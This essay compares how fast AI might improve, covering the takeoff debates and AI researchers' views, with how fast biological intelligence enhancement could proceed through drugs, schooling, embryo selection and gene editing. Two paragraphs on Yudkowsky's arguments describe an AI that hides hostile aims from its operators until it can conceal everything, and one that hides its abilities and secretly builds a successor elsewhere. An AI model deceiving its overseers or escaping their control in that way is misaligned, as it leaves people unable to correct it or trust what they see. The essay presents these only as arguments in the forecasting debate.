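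The study included two AI trends, and neither jumped ahead by even ten years' worth of progress. Chess ratings rose so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in its field. Two trends are too few to settle much, and neither measures general ability.

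Grace wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) that she found none of the arguments for a jump very compelling, though she suspected she was missing something. The finished study later persuaded her that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still uncommon. A typical trend had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a large, robust jump in any year. She also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect fast progress to continue rather than return to the old rate.

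This history is the best evidence for gradualism because it doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. It puts the burden of proof on people who expect a jump. But a base rate from ships, bridges and guns is weak evidence when there is a specific reason to think AI is different.

### A smooth economy and a new kind of mind

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepts that every advanced AI will have a slightly worse predecessor, just as the Chicago pile was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it succeeded. But he objects to the assumption that a system with 95% of the technology will have at least 10% of the impact.

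He gives several reasons why it might not. He says AlphaGo added only a little to earlier AI methods but still broke the trend in Go. A small gain in ability might also change how an AI behaves and make it much more dangerous. An AI with hostile aims that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to do nothing suspicious, but once it can hide everything, it has reason to act.

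He also asks where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and now has a tenth of its market value, or the cryptocurrency that handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. These examples don't support his argument, because Amazon started as a small bookseller and Bitcoin as a hobby for a few enthusiasts, and both grew for years. Christiano's argument doesn't require the worse version to belong to somebody else, so Amazon in its early years counts as a worse version of Amazon. The examples do suggest that one project can end up with most of the gains.

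Yudkowsky is more persuasive about economic output. He expects world output to stay close to its trend, growing at perhaps 5% a year, until AI abruptly kills everyone. He thinks this is because inventions have to pass through regulators, customers and existing businesses, which limit their effect on output. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes very little, because design is no longer what delays vaccines. A superintelligence able to build its own molecular machines would need neither customers nor permission. Past technologies needed both, so the smooth growth they produced can't rule out a sudden change from such an AI.

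Yudkowsky and Christiano also contains a sketch of how this might happen. A company uses an AI on a dozen internal projects, including building smaller AIs. The next version works on itself and becomes better at AI design, so the company gives it ten times the computing power. The result is general enough to realise that it should hide its abilities, and it secretly builds a successor elsewhere. Yudkowsky offers this as a counterexample, not a forecast. It shows that gradual technical progress can coexist with a sudden effect on the world. But the sketch also has intermediate steps, each valuable enough to persuade the company to spend more. These steps do not appear in the growth statistics because they happen inside one laboratory over a short time. So the reply weakens Christiano's way of measuring takeoff much more than it weakens his claim that worse versions come first.

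### Davidson's three years

In Davidson's 2023 model, a continuous takeoff could still be quick. The model is "compute-centric", meaning an AI's ability depends on how much computing power went into its training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. AI that can do all of the tasks in the economy needs more of this adjusted compute than AI that can do 20% of them. The length of the takeoff depends on the size of this gap and how fast developers cross it.

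Developers move from partial to full automation faster and faster because AI helps with the research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the sequence. Early systems such as Codex, an AI coding tool, speed up research slightly. Later ones might speed it up more by predicting good settings for a training run, and autonomous systems close to human level could eventually do the vast majority of the research. The last stages therefore take much less time than the old trend would suggest. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them.

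Suppose, to use invented figures, that full automation needs 10,000 times as much adjusted compute as 20% automation. If the supply grows fourfold a year, closing the gap takes 6.6 years. If AI's contribution and a rush of investment raise the growth to an average of twentyfold a year, it takes about three years. If the gap is only a hundredfold, the faster growth closes it in about 18 months. Progress is continuous in all three cases, so knowing that it will be continuous isn't enough to predict how long it will take.

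The three-year figure is now out of date. It came from modelling AI's spread through tasks across the economy while chips and spending also grew. Davidson's later work, for the research group Forethought, starts from AI that can do all of AI research and examines how much better software alone could make it on a fixed stock of chips. A laboratory could reach that point while AI still did little of the world's other work, so the share of all tasks that AI can do is a poor guide to when the fastest progress will begin. If better software speeds up further research enough, several years of progress could happen in less than one year.

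### Hanson's many small innovations

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in arguing for gradual progress, but their forecasts differ. Hanson thought AI would probably begin with uploaded human brains. That now looks unlikely, because machine learning has since progressed much faster than uploading, but his argument about innovation doesn't depend on it.

Hanson thinks that a capable mind, company or economy owes its ability to a vast number of small useful things, such as facts, methods and tools. Few matter much individually, and no organisation discovers more than a small share. In the 2008 debate he imagined a company, UberTool, that claimed to have found a set of tools so good at improving one another that it would soon outdo the rest of the world. He thought investors would be right to doubt it. The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory,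 which developed the mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s, partly to make its own work more productive. Its excellent ideas spread to everyone else.

Suppose that a thousand firms each produce one useful innovation a year and share it. One firm then becomes fifty times as inventive. If it works in isolation, it has 50 new innovations a year, while each of the other firms has 999. If it copies everything the others share and keeps its own discoveries secret, it has 1,049, about 5% more than they do. It pulls far ahead only if it starts to produce close to as many innovations as all the other firms combined.

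In 2008 it was hard to see how any firm could do that. A company that can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher might do it, at least within the field of AI. Language models also weaken Hanson's case because one training run gives a single system much of the knowledge that he expected to stay scattered among specialists. He was more accurate about where improvements come from. Recent progress has depended on many changes to data, chips and training methods, and several companies sell models of similar ability.

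### Erdil's bottlenecks

Erdil argues that change will be slower because intelligence is only one of the inputs needed to produce almost anything, and when one input becomes plentiful, the others limit output. Suppose a better battery takes ten months to develop, five for design and five for building and testing prototypes. An AI that did the design instantly would cut the total to five months. A much cleverer AI would do no better unless it could also shorten the building and testing. Further progress requires more laboratories, robots, power stations and factories, which people or machines have to build first.

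On this view, growth could still speed up a great deal, but only as fast as the physical economy can expand. Erdil also thought that some of the missing abilities would be hard to produce. He debated the question with his colleague Matthew Barnett in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more for AI to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. They disagreed mainly about whether acting as a capable agent is much harder than mastering specialised skills.

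By November 2026 Erdil's timelines had become much shorter. In the debate Patel hosted, he faced Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario. They disagreed mainly about what Erdil calls a software-only singularity, in which the stock of chips and the supply of real-world data stay roughly fixed, but AI learns to use them so much more efficiently that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, because he thought the evidence was too weak to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil expected that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any game on Steam, the video-game store, and robots would fold laundry at about human speed.

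The change in Erdil's view is hard to measure exactly because full automation by 2040 and substantial growth in 30 years are different milestones. Still, Erdil, the best-known defender of the slower view, now gives up to a one-in-five chance to the event he argues against. The two men agreed that the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge and that either forecast justifies serious planning.

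Bottlenecks are a much better argument for slow change in the economy than for slow change in AI. A new battery has to be tested in a laboratory, but an AI company can test many software changes inside a data centre, where the main physical limit is compute for experiments. AI research could therefore advance quickly while factories and hospitals changed at roughly their usual speed. Narayanan, a computer scientist who describes AI as a "normal technology", makes a similarly limited claim in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He takes recursive self-improvement seriously, but says that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Yudkowsky's vaccine example relies on the same bottlenecks. Yudkowsky and Erdil disagree about whether an AI could become capable enough to get around them before the economy had caught up.

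### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers are divided along similar lines. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. The interviewers found them through papers on self-improving AI, conference workshops and personal recommendations.

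Seventeen of the 25 described much the same path, in which AI first helps people to program, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs the whole research cycle itself. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

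Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome, and they were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Their scepticism is odd, because the need for a breakthrough is also the main premise of people who expect a jump. If the academics are right about the obstacles, progress may be slower for now and more abrupt later, but if the company researchers are right, it should be smoother and come sooner.

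Both groups' surroundings probably influence their views. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of recursive improvement, and one pointed to having seen first-hand how quickly earlier doubts proved wrong. Some participants noted that believers are more likely to join these companies, which also need to impress investors. One PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

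The sample can't show how common any of these opinions is. About one in seven of the 182 people invited took part, and many of them had already worked on related questions. One author devised the categories alone, and an AI model sorted the answers for the charts. The interviews are also more than a year old, and opinions about AI may have changed since then. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave.

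One of those reasons complicates the case for gradual improvement. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can speed up AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. They thought a company would want to keep such a tool from its rivals and save scarce compute for its own research. Others replied that companies need revenue and can't afford to hold back a product while competitors sell theirs. If companies kept their models private, Christiano's intermediate versions would still exist, but outsiders wouldn't see them. A laboratory could improve its models smoothly for a year and then release the latest one, so outsiders would see a year of progress all at once.

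## The case that biological enhancement is slow

The usual argument for expecting biological enhancement to be slow is that natural selection has already tested small changes to the human brain. It has acted on human brains for hundreds of thousands of years, so a simple improvement that did no harm would probably have spread to everyone by now. This would explain why a few more small changes might not take people far beyond their present ability, even if fairly small changes separate human brains from those of apes. AI developers have been searching for only a few decades, and there is no similar reason to think they have already found the easy gains.

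### Why people aren't already smarter

Long before his debates about AI takeoff, Yudkowsky (1996) argued in *Algernon's Law* that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". The name comes from *Flowers for Algernon*, a story in which an operation makes a mouse and then a man brilliant before both decline. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, calls the same idea the Algernon argument.

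In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose a test for any enhancement, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. If the change would be an improvement, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If there is no good answer, the enhancement probably doesn't work or has a hidden drawback. But there is often a good answer, such as that we evolved for conditions different from today's. Similarly, a mechanic who could never design a car can still fit tyres for icy roads to one that was designed for other roads.

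Some of the old drawbacks of a better brain matter much less today. The brain takes about 60% of a newborn's energy, which was a serious burden when food was scarce, but most people in rich countries now have plenty to eat. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, but surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, conclude that a treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy, or gave people more mental energy in exchange for more calories, would pass the test. They are more cautious about drugs that reduce sleep, since sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

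Evolution also misses some improvements. It can't make silicon chips, and it can't produce a change that helps only when complete if every intermediate step is harmful. Even helpful mutations spread slowly. One that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 people to half the population. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, or most of the time that modern humans have existed.

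Finally, people want things that evolution never selected for, such as contraception. Reading and mathematics may be other examples, because both are too recent for evolution to have done much to improve them. Bostrom and colleagues think fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve these abilities, perhaps in exchange for a weaker sense of smell or memory for landmarks.

Even with these exceptions, the argument is strong against a pill or a single gene that makes healthy people much cleverer without drawbacks, but it is much weaker against genetic methods that combine many variants people already carry. Thousands of variants affect intelligence, most of them by a small fraction of an IQ point, and selection on such tiny effects is far too weak to have made the better version of each one universal. People with an IQ of 130 are also common enough to show that this level of ability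 doesn't bring terrible drawbacks. Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long cost-benefit analysis, reports that the variants that go with higher intelligence tend to go with less disease, which is the opposite of what a steep biological trade-off would produce. So if genetic enhancement is slow, the reasons have to be mostly practical.

*The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers iodine and coffee as counterexamples. Iodine supplements raise intelligence where diets lack iodine, by three or four IQ points according to one participant in the discussion of *SRG 4*. But they correct a deficiency, and evolution can't build a brain that works without a nutrient it needs. Extra iodine doesn't raise intelligence in people who already get enough. Coffee would be a better counterexample if its effect were large enough to count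 as a major enhancement, but the evidence on stronger stimulants makes that unlikely.

### What drugs and schooling achieve

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of modafinil, methylphenidate (Ritalin) or d-amphetamine in healthy adults who had slept normally. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations on average and methylphenidate by 0.21, while d-amphetamine had no detectable effect. Methylphenidate's largest effects were on recall and sustained attention, each a little over 0.4 standard deviations.

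On the IQ scale, 0.12 and 0.21 standard deviations would be about two and three points. That conversion overstates the benefit, because most of the tests measured narrow skills and the effect lasts only as long as the drug does. The averages are also uncertain, because Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 studies whose necessary figures they couldn't get. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, an earlier analysis by Ilieva, Hook and Farah, covered 48 studies and 1,409 people. It had similar results, with a moderate gain in remembering material after a delay and no significant gain in working memory, the ability to hold and use several pieces of information at once.

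The drugs' drawbacks may be clearer on harder tasks. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave people the same three drugs or a placebo and asked them to solve knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. People on the drugs spent longer and tried more steps, but the sets they chose were worth less. Their chance of finding the best set, about 50%, didn't fall significantly. The drugs seem to have made people work harder but less effectively. This fits the evolutionary argument, which predicts that pushing a healthy brain towards more effort or narrower focus will usually make it worse at something else.

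Schooling has a larger effect. A meta-analysis of 42 datasets by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that an extra year of education raised IQ by one to five points, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *One Year of School Comes With an IQ Bump, Meta-Analysis Shows*. The size of the gain depends on the comparison. Children who started school a year earlier because of their birthdays gained 5.2 points. When governments raised the school-leaving age, the extra year added about 2.1 points. Studies that followed people through higher education and adjusted for their earlier test scores found a gain of 1.2 points a year.

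The higher-education figure is the least reliable. Brighter people are more likely to go to university, and an imperfect childhood test can't fully adjust for that, so some of the earlier difference in ability gets counted as an effect of studying. In *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability*, Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) corrected for this and for the crude scale of the adult test in one large British dataset, and the effect fell to 0.4 points a year, or less than two points for a four-year degree.

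None of this contradicts the evolutionary argument, because education takes years and supplies knowledge that genes can't carry. But education is a useful standard for judging the drugs, and a year of basic schooling has a larger and better-established effect than any of them. Rich countries already have most of that gain, since nearly every child there attends school for a decade or more.

Environmental change has also produced the largest known rise in test scores. For much of the twentieth century, average scores rose by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, which may now be ending. Readers of *SRG 4* attribute it to various combinations of better nutrition, smaller families and less lead in children's blood. How much of it was a rise in general intelligence is disputed, but the Flynn effect shows that biological improvement doesn't require genetic change. It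 also reached whole populations without clinic visits, which are the main obstacle to spreading embryo selection.

### The arithmetic of embryo selection

In IVF, doctors collect eggs, fertilise them in a laboratory and place an embryo in the womb. A clinic can take a few cells from each embryo beforehand and read its DNA. A polygenic score then adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ, and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over choosing at random is roughly

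IQ points gained = 15 × √(v/2) × m

Here *v* is the share of the variation in IQ across a population that the score accounts for, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The last term, *m*, is how far the best of several embryos should be above their average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos, *m* is 1.54.

The formula halves *v* because the embryos are siblings. Suppose the score has variance V among adults. A child's score is on average halfway between its parents' scores. If the parents are unrelated and pair up at random, the variance of that midpoint is (V + V)/4 = V/2, so half of the variation in the next generation is between families. A couple can't select on that half, because all their embryos have the same parents. The other half is the variation among siblings, which comes from the shuffling of genes when eggs and sperm form.

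With a score that accounts for 16% of the variation, √(0.16/2) is about 0.28 standard deviations, or 4.2 IQ points. The best of ten embryos should then be 4.2 × 1.54 = 6.5 points above the average embryo. Because the gain grows with the square root of the share of variation the score accounts for, roughly doubling that share from 16% to 33% raises the gain only from 6.5 points to 9.4.

| Embryos to choose from | Score accounts for 16% | 33% | 50% |
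|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 points | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 15.3 | 18.8 |

Each additional embryo also tends to help less than the one before. Going from 10 embryos to 100 raises *m* from 1.54 to about 2.51, so the gain grows by only 63%. The tenth embryo has a one in ten chance of being the best so far. The hundredth has a one in 100 chance, and if it is the best, it usually beats the previous best by a smaller margin. Ordinary IVF also produces far fewer than 100 embryos. Branwen gives about five as typical and says that doctors can't safely stimulate the ovaries to release many more eggs than they do now.

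The largest gain in the table is 18.8 IQ points. That would be a great deal for one child, but it would raise an average IQ of 100 only to about 119, which is still within the ordinary human range. Larger gains require either several rounds of selection before a birth or a way to change the DNA directly.

### How good the scores are

Published estimates differ mainly because they assume different values of *v*. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, assumed that the part of IQ a score could predict would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos, which is the 50% column above. Choosing the best of ten would then add about 11.5 points. No score was close to that accurate, so this was an estimate of what might become possible. Even so, they expected embryo selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over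 the next 50 years.

Branwen's ceiling is lower, at about nine points from ten embryos, because the common variants that scores rely on explained only about a third of the variation in the available tests. The best score of 2016 gave a gain of about three points. Karavani and colleagues found a gain of around 2.5 points in 2019 and concluded that screening embryos for such traits had limited utility.

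Herasight, an American company that sells embryo selection, has since reported a much better score. It accounts for 16% of the variation in results on a short reasoning test taken by participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Herasight replicated the result in a study of American children who had taken a broader set of ten tests. These figures come from the company's own validation study of its private model, which Emil Kirkegaard, an enthusiastic supporter of embryo selection, summarises in the magazine Aporia.

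The comparison between siblings is more important, because a score can work across a population for reasons that don't help in choosing an embryo. If parents with many of the relevant variants also buy more books, for example, their children may do better partly because of the books, and this will inflate the score's apparent effect. Siblings grow up with the same books, so comparing them removes this bias. Herasight's score kept about 90% of its effect among siblings, which is a good result but reduces the expected gain from choosing the best of ten embryos to about 5.9 points.

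Kirkegaard thinks the real effect is larger than the raw figures. The UK Biobank test has only 13 questions, and the scores of people who took it twice correlated at just 0.61. An unreliable test makes any predictor look less accurate than it is. After correction for this, the predictor's correlation with ability is about 0.45, which gives a gain of roughly seven points from ten embryos. A reader of Kirkegaard's article mentions a gain of nine points from ten embryos, but at this accuracy that would take about twenty.

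The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by a critic of the industry, uses a simulation of 100,000 families to estimate that the best possible score of this kind would gain about six IQ points from ten embryos. Herasight's sibling result implies that the company has already achieved almost exactly this. Either it has reached the limit much sooner than expected, or one of the two figures is wrong, perhaps because they rest on different intelligence tests. Kirkegaard suggests that an independent institute should collect its own data and test every company's score on people whose data the company has never seen. This would settle most of the question without waiting for new children, because the scores can be tested on adult siblings.

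The disagreement matters more for customers than for the pace of biological enhancement. The critic expects six points from ten embryos and the optimists of 2014 hoped for 11.5, but both figures are below one standard deviation.

### From ten embryos to one child

The formula assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby, but many transfers fail. Suppose a couple has five embryos and each transfer has an even chance of producing a child. The clinic transfers the highest-scoring embryo first and works down the list until one succeeds. The top-scoring embryo becomes the child half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on. With the 16% score, the expected gain falls from 4.9 points to 2.8. If the score works 90% as well among siblings, the gain falls to about 2.5.

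Branwen used data from two groups of real patients to model these losses, which included eggs that yielded no usable embryo, embryos that didn't survive freezing, and miscarriages. The three-point gain available from ten embryos in 2016 shrank to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. A better score would raise both figures, but the couples who most need IVF often have the fewest embryos to choose from.

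The gain also depends on ancestry, because most of the people whose DNA went into today's scores have European ancestors. A variant in the score often has no effect itself but tends to be inherited with one that does, and these pairings differ between populations. Herasight reports that its own score kept 64% of its effect among Black Americans. If that also holds among siblings, the 2.5 points in the example would fall to 1.6.

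Parents also care about traits other than intelligence. A couple worried about schizophrenia or heart disease may choose the embryo with the lowest risk, whatever its IQ score. If parents give equal weight to four unrelated traits, the expected gain in each is half what it would be if they selected on that trait alone. In practice, traits are correlated, often helpfully. A higher score on Herasight's intelligence predictor goes with slightly lower rates of ADHD and several diseases, although it had almost no relation to Alzheimer's disease, which Kirkegaard finds odd. Branwen thinks selecting on many traits at once is plainly better for families, and it may well be, but it raises IQ more slowly than selecting on IQ alone.

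Professional bodies currently advise against using polygenic scores to choose embryos at all. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics took that position in 2024, and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine has since taken much the same one. Both were mainly considering disease risk, where the benefit to a family is easier to define than it is for IQ. Their advice isn't law in the United States, and companies sell the service. But many doctors follow the advice, so embryo selection of this kind is unlikely to become a routine part of IVF while the main societies consider it unready.

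### Slow spread through a population

Few births begin with IVF, about one in forty in the United States. The treatment requires weeks of hormone injections and an operation to collect the eggs, and it often fails, so most couples who can conceive without it do. Testing the embryos is cheap by comparison. Branwen put the price at $1,500 plus $200 per embryo in 2016, but doubts that embryo selection could ever account for much more than a tenth of American births.

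Suppose selection did reach a tenth of births straight away, with an average gain of five points, which is optimistic. The average IQ of newborns would be half a point higher than without selection. For the first 20 years, this would have almost no effect on the adult workforce. After 40 years, a little under half of the people aged 20 to 65 would have been born since selection began, and the average IQ of everyone in that age range would be about 0.2 points higher. Over the same period, the Flynn effect at its old rate would have added 12 points.

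Changes in average IQ understate embryo selection's effect on science, which depends heavily on a small number of very able people. Adding five points to a child's expected IQ would raise the chance of a score above 145 from about one in 740 to roughly one in 300. If a tenth of births in the United States had this gain, around 700 more such children would be born each year, an increase of about 15%. That would be worthwhile, and it is the best argument that embryo selection could matter well before it changes the average. But 15% more exceptional researchers would speed up science only modestly, and the benefit would come late. A child conceived in 2027 will probably not do independent research until after 2050. In the debate Patel hosted in November 2026, even Erdil, who argued for the slower view, gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation.

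Drugs would avoid the wait for altered embryos to grow up. A pill that raised intelligence could reach hundreds of millions of adults within a few years, as coffee did once ships could carry it cheaply. The case for slow progress with drugs rests entirely on the small effects of those found so far, so a better drug would quickly change the forecast.

Safety concerns also cause delay, though how much depends on the method. Choosing between embryos doesn't alter anyone's DNA, and the child might have been born anyway, so the main risks come from IVF itself and from other traits correlated with the genetic score used to choose. Editing DNA could introduce errors, and the effects of some might not appear until middle age. Regulators would have good reason to want many years of evidence before allowing editing on a large scale.

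Even a direct test of simple embryo selection would take a long time. According to Branwen, the first baby born after selection on several polygenic scores arrived in mid-2020 and is now six. To detect a gain of 2.5 IQ points reliably, a trial would need about 570 children whose parents chose an embryo by score and as many whose embryo was picked at random. Few couples would agree to random assignment. Researchers would then have to wait until the children were at least teenagers, because genes account for less of the variation in IQ in childhood than they do later. By the time the results came in, clinics would have replaced the score several times.

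## The case that biological enhancement could speed up

Most of the delay in genetic enhancement comes from waiting for children to grow up. People who think biology could move faster want either to make much larger improvements in each generation or to enhance adults, who could use the extra ability straight away.

### Pearce's biohackers

The boldest case, made by the philosopher David Pearce in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), applies Good's argument to adults. Someone edits their own genes to become better at editing genes, uses the extra ability to make a better edit, and so on. Changes to DNA last, unlike the effects of a drug, so each gain can build on the one before.

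Pearce thinks the fast route to biological enhancement is for living people to edit the genes in their own cells, using specialised AI to simulate each change first. Most of them would need to understand DNA no better than computer users understand machine code. He expects this to begin almost unnoticeably and then explode later this century. He also thinks parents will choose and later edit their children's genes, and that each generation will be better at designing the next, but that this slower route will take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years".

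Pearce answers the Algernon argument by pointing out that engineers, unlike evolution, could make several changes at once and so skip any harmful steps in between. His own example suggests that this would be hard. Mice with extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor involved in learning, learn faster but also seem to feel more pain. A person who copied the change might then alter a second gene, SCN9A, to dull the pain. But some mutations in SCN9A abolish pain completely, which is dangerous, so that edit would need its own safeguards. Pearce admits that such complications "soon snowball" and relies on software to manage them.

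Proper trials would be slow too. Pearce says they would take decades and might be impossible because everyone is genetically unique. Randomised trials average over the differences between people, so the obstacle is time rather than uniqueness. Pearce expects biohackers to skip trials and experiment on themselves without permission. That would save time but make it hard to tell what had worked, since someone who scores three points higher after an edit may just have had practice at the test. Self-improvement depends on keeping the changes that help and dropping the rest, so these biohackers may not improve much.

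### Several generations before one birth

Pearce may have dismissed the route through children too quickly, because laboratories might be able to run several generations before anyone is born. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the current form of this idea to Carl Shulman in 2009. It would work as follows:

1. Several couples provide eggs and sperm. The laboratory makes embryos, reads their DNA and picks the one with the highest polygenic score from each couple.
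2. It takes stem cells, which can become any kind of cell in the body, from the chosen embryos.
3. It turns stem cells from one embryo into eggs and stem cells from another into sperm.
4. It crosses them to make new embryos, scores these and picks the best again.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 several times, and a woman then carries an embryo from the last round.

If each laboratory generation took a year, four of them would take four years instead of about a century.

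Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos once would add 11.5 IQ points. For repeated selection, they gave upper limits of 65 points after five rounds and 130 after ten. Starting from an average of 100, that would mean an IQ of 165, which fewer than one in 100,000 people have today, or 230, which is too far off the scale to mean anything. These are limits because later rounds should add less than the first. Once both parents have two copies of the better version of a variant, all their embryos have it too, so there is no difference left to select for. This happens slowly because there are thousands of variants, but repeated selection has other problems.

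The score becomes less accurate with each generation, because it relies partly on variants that have no effect themselves but sit near ones that do, and genetic shuffling separates some of these pairs. Cattle breeders keep their scores accurate by measuring each new generation of animals. Nobody could do that with the intermediate embryos, because they never grow up to be tested.

The laboratory also has to avoid crossing close relatives, which would expose harmful mutations and leave less variation to select from. Avoiding such crosses for five rounds would take 16 couples. Their chosen embryos would be crossed in eight pairs, and later rounds would have four crosses, then two, then one. The final child would get about a sixteenth of its DNA from each couple. Even after two rounds, the child would be a couple's genetic grandchild. Many parents want a child of their own, so demand for later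 rounds might be small.

Shulman and Bostrom also assumed a score that accounted for half of the variation in IQ. Selecting from ten embryos with the best score reported so far should gain about 5.9 points, so by the same arithmetic, five rounds would gain no more than about 30. That is still a large gain, about twice what a perfect version of ordinary selection could achieve with ten embryos.

### Eggs and sperm from other cells

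All of this requires working human eggs and sperm made from other cells. Biologists have done this with mouse cells, but human cells have proved much harder. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi's team turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and those into eggs, which produced healthy pups that later had healthy pups of their own.

In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University took a shortcut by putting the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg and making it discard half of its chromosomes. According to Scientific Frontline's *Researchers develop functional eggs from human skin cells* (2025), 9% of the resulting eggs developed for six days after fertilisation, to the stage at which clinics usually transfer an embryo, compared with about a third in natural reproduction. The team still has to learn how to give each egg the right chromosomes, and Discover Magazine's *Turning Skin Cells Into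 Viable Human Eggs Could be a Milestone* reports that they expect this to take at least another decade. At a 9% success rate, getting ten embryos to choose from would take about 110 eggs. The method uses up a donated egg for every egg it makes, so it can't provide the supply that iterated selection needs.

Making eggs from stem cells could speed up biological enhancement. In June 2026 the American company Conception announced what it calls *The first early human eggs from stem cells*. Its researchers turned blood cells into stem cells and grew those into thousands of miniature ovaries containing immature eggs. The eggs had begun to assemble the machinery that pairs up chromosomes, but the company hasn't yet grown them to maturity.

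Sperm had reached a similar stage by August. Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026) reports that Kotaro Sasaki's team at the University of Pennsylvania turned skin or blood cells into early-stage sperm cells, the closest anyone had come to functional human sperm. According to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*, the team combined the cells with supporting cells from mouse testes and transplanted them into live mice. Some of the cells started the division that leads to sperm, but none matured. Some people already claim to have made human sperm in the laboratory, though Delange (2026), in *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, thinks it is too soon to sell it.

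The best reason to expect further progress is that research on lab-made eggs and sperm doesn't depend on anyone wanting cleverer children. Infertile couples, same-sex couples and older women would all be customers, and their children would provide the first evidence of safety. Iterated selection would probably come years after the first of these births, because a fertility clinic needs to make eggs or sperm only once per child, while iterated selection would repeat the process in each line of cells and risk new damage each time. Before then, plentiful eggs would also help ordinary embryo selection, though each additional egg would help less.

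### Editing many variants at once

Gene editing could avoid the repeated crosses by changing the DNA of a single embryo. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, calculated how this might affect common diseases. They assumed that the variants linked to each disease cause it and that editors could change them without mistakes. Changing ten variants would then cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, and of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%. Changing five would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations.

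A similar change in intelligence would be 75 IQ points, but it would take far more than five edits. A few edits can lower cholesterol a great deal because some rare variants have large effects and nearly everyone lacks them. Intelligence depends on perhaps 10,000 to 24,000 variants that contribute about 0.2 points each, according to *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), by the pseudonymous writers GeneSmith and kman. At that rate, ten edits would add two points, and one standard deviation (15 points) would take 75 edits, all of them correct. Visscher and colleagues think that in about 30 years it might be possible to edit tens or hundreds of disease variants at once, but they don't model intelligence.

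Editing depends more than selection on identifying the causal variants. Suppose five neighbouring variants nearly always occur together and only one of them affects IQ. An embryo with the right stretch of DNA has all five, so selection works without knowing which one matters. An editor that changes a single letter has to change the right one, and a guess would succeed one time in five. For traits such as cholesterol, the loss is proportional to the share of wrong guesses. For diseases, the loss can be greater. If the top two of the ten variants for coronary artery disease were not causal, editing all ten would cut the risk about 9.5-fold instead of 32-fold.

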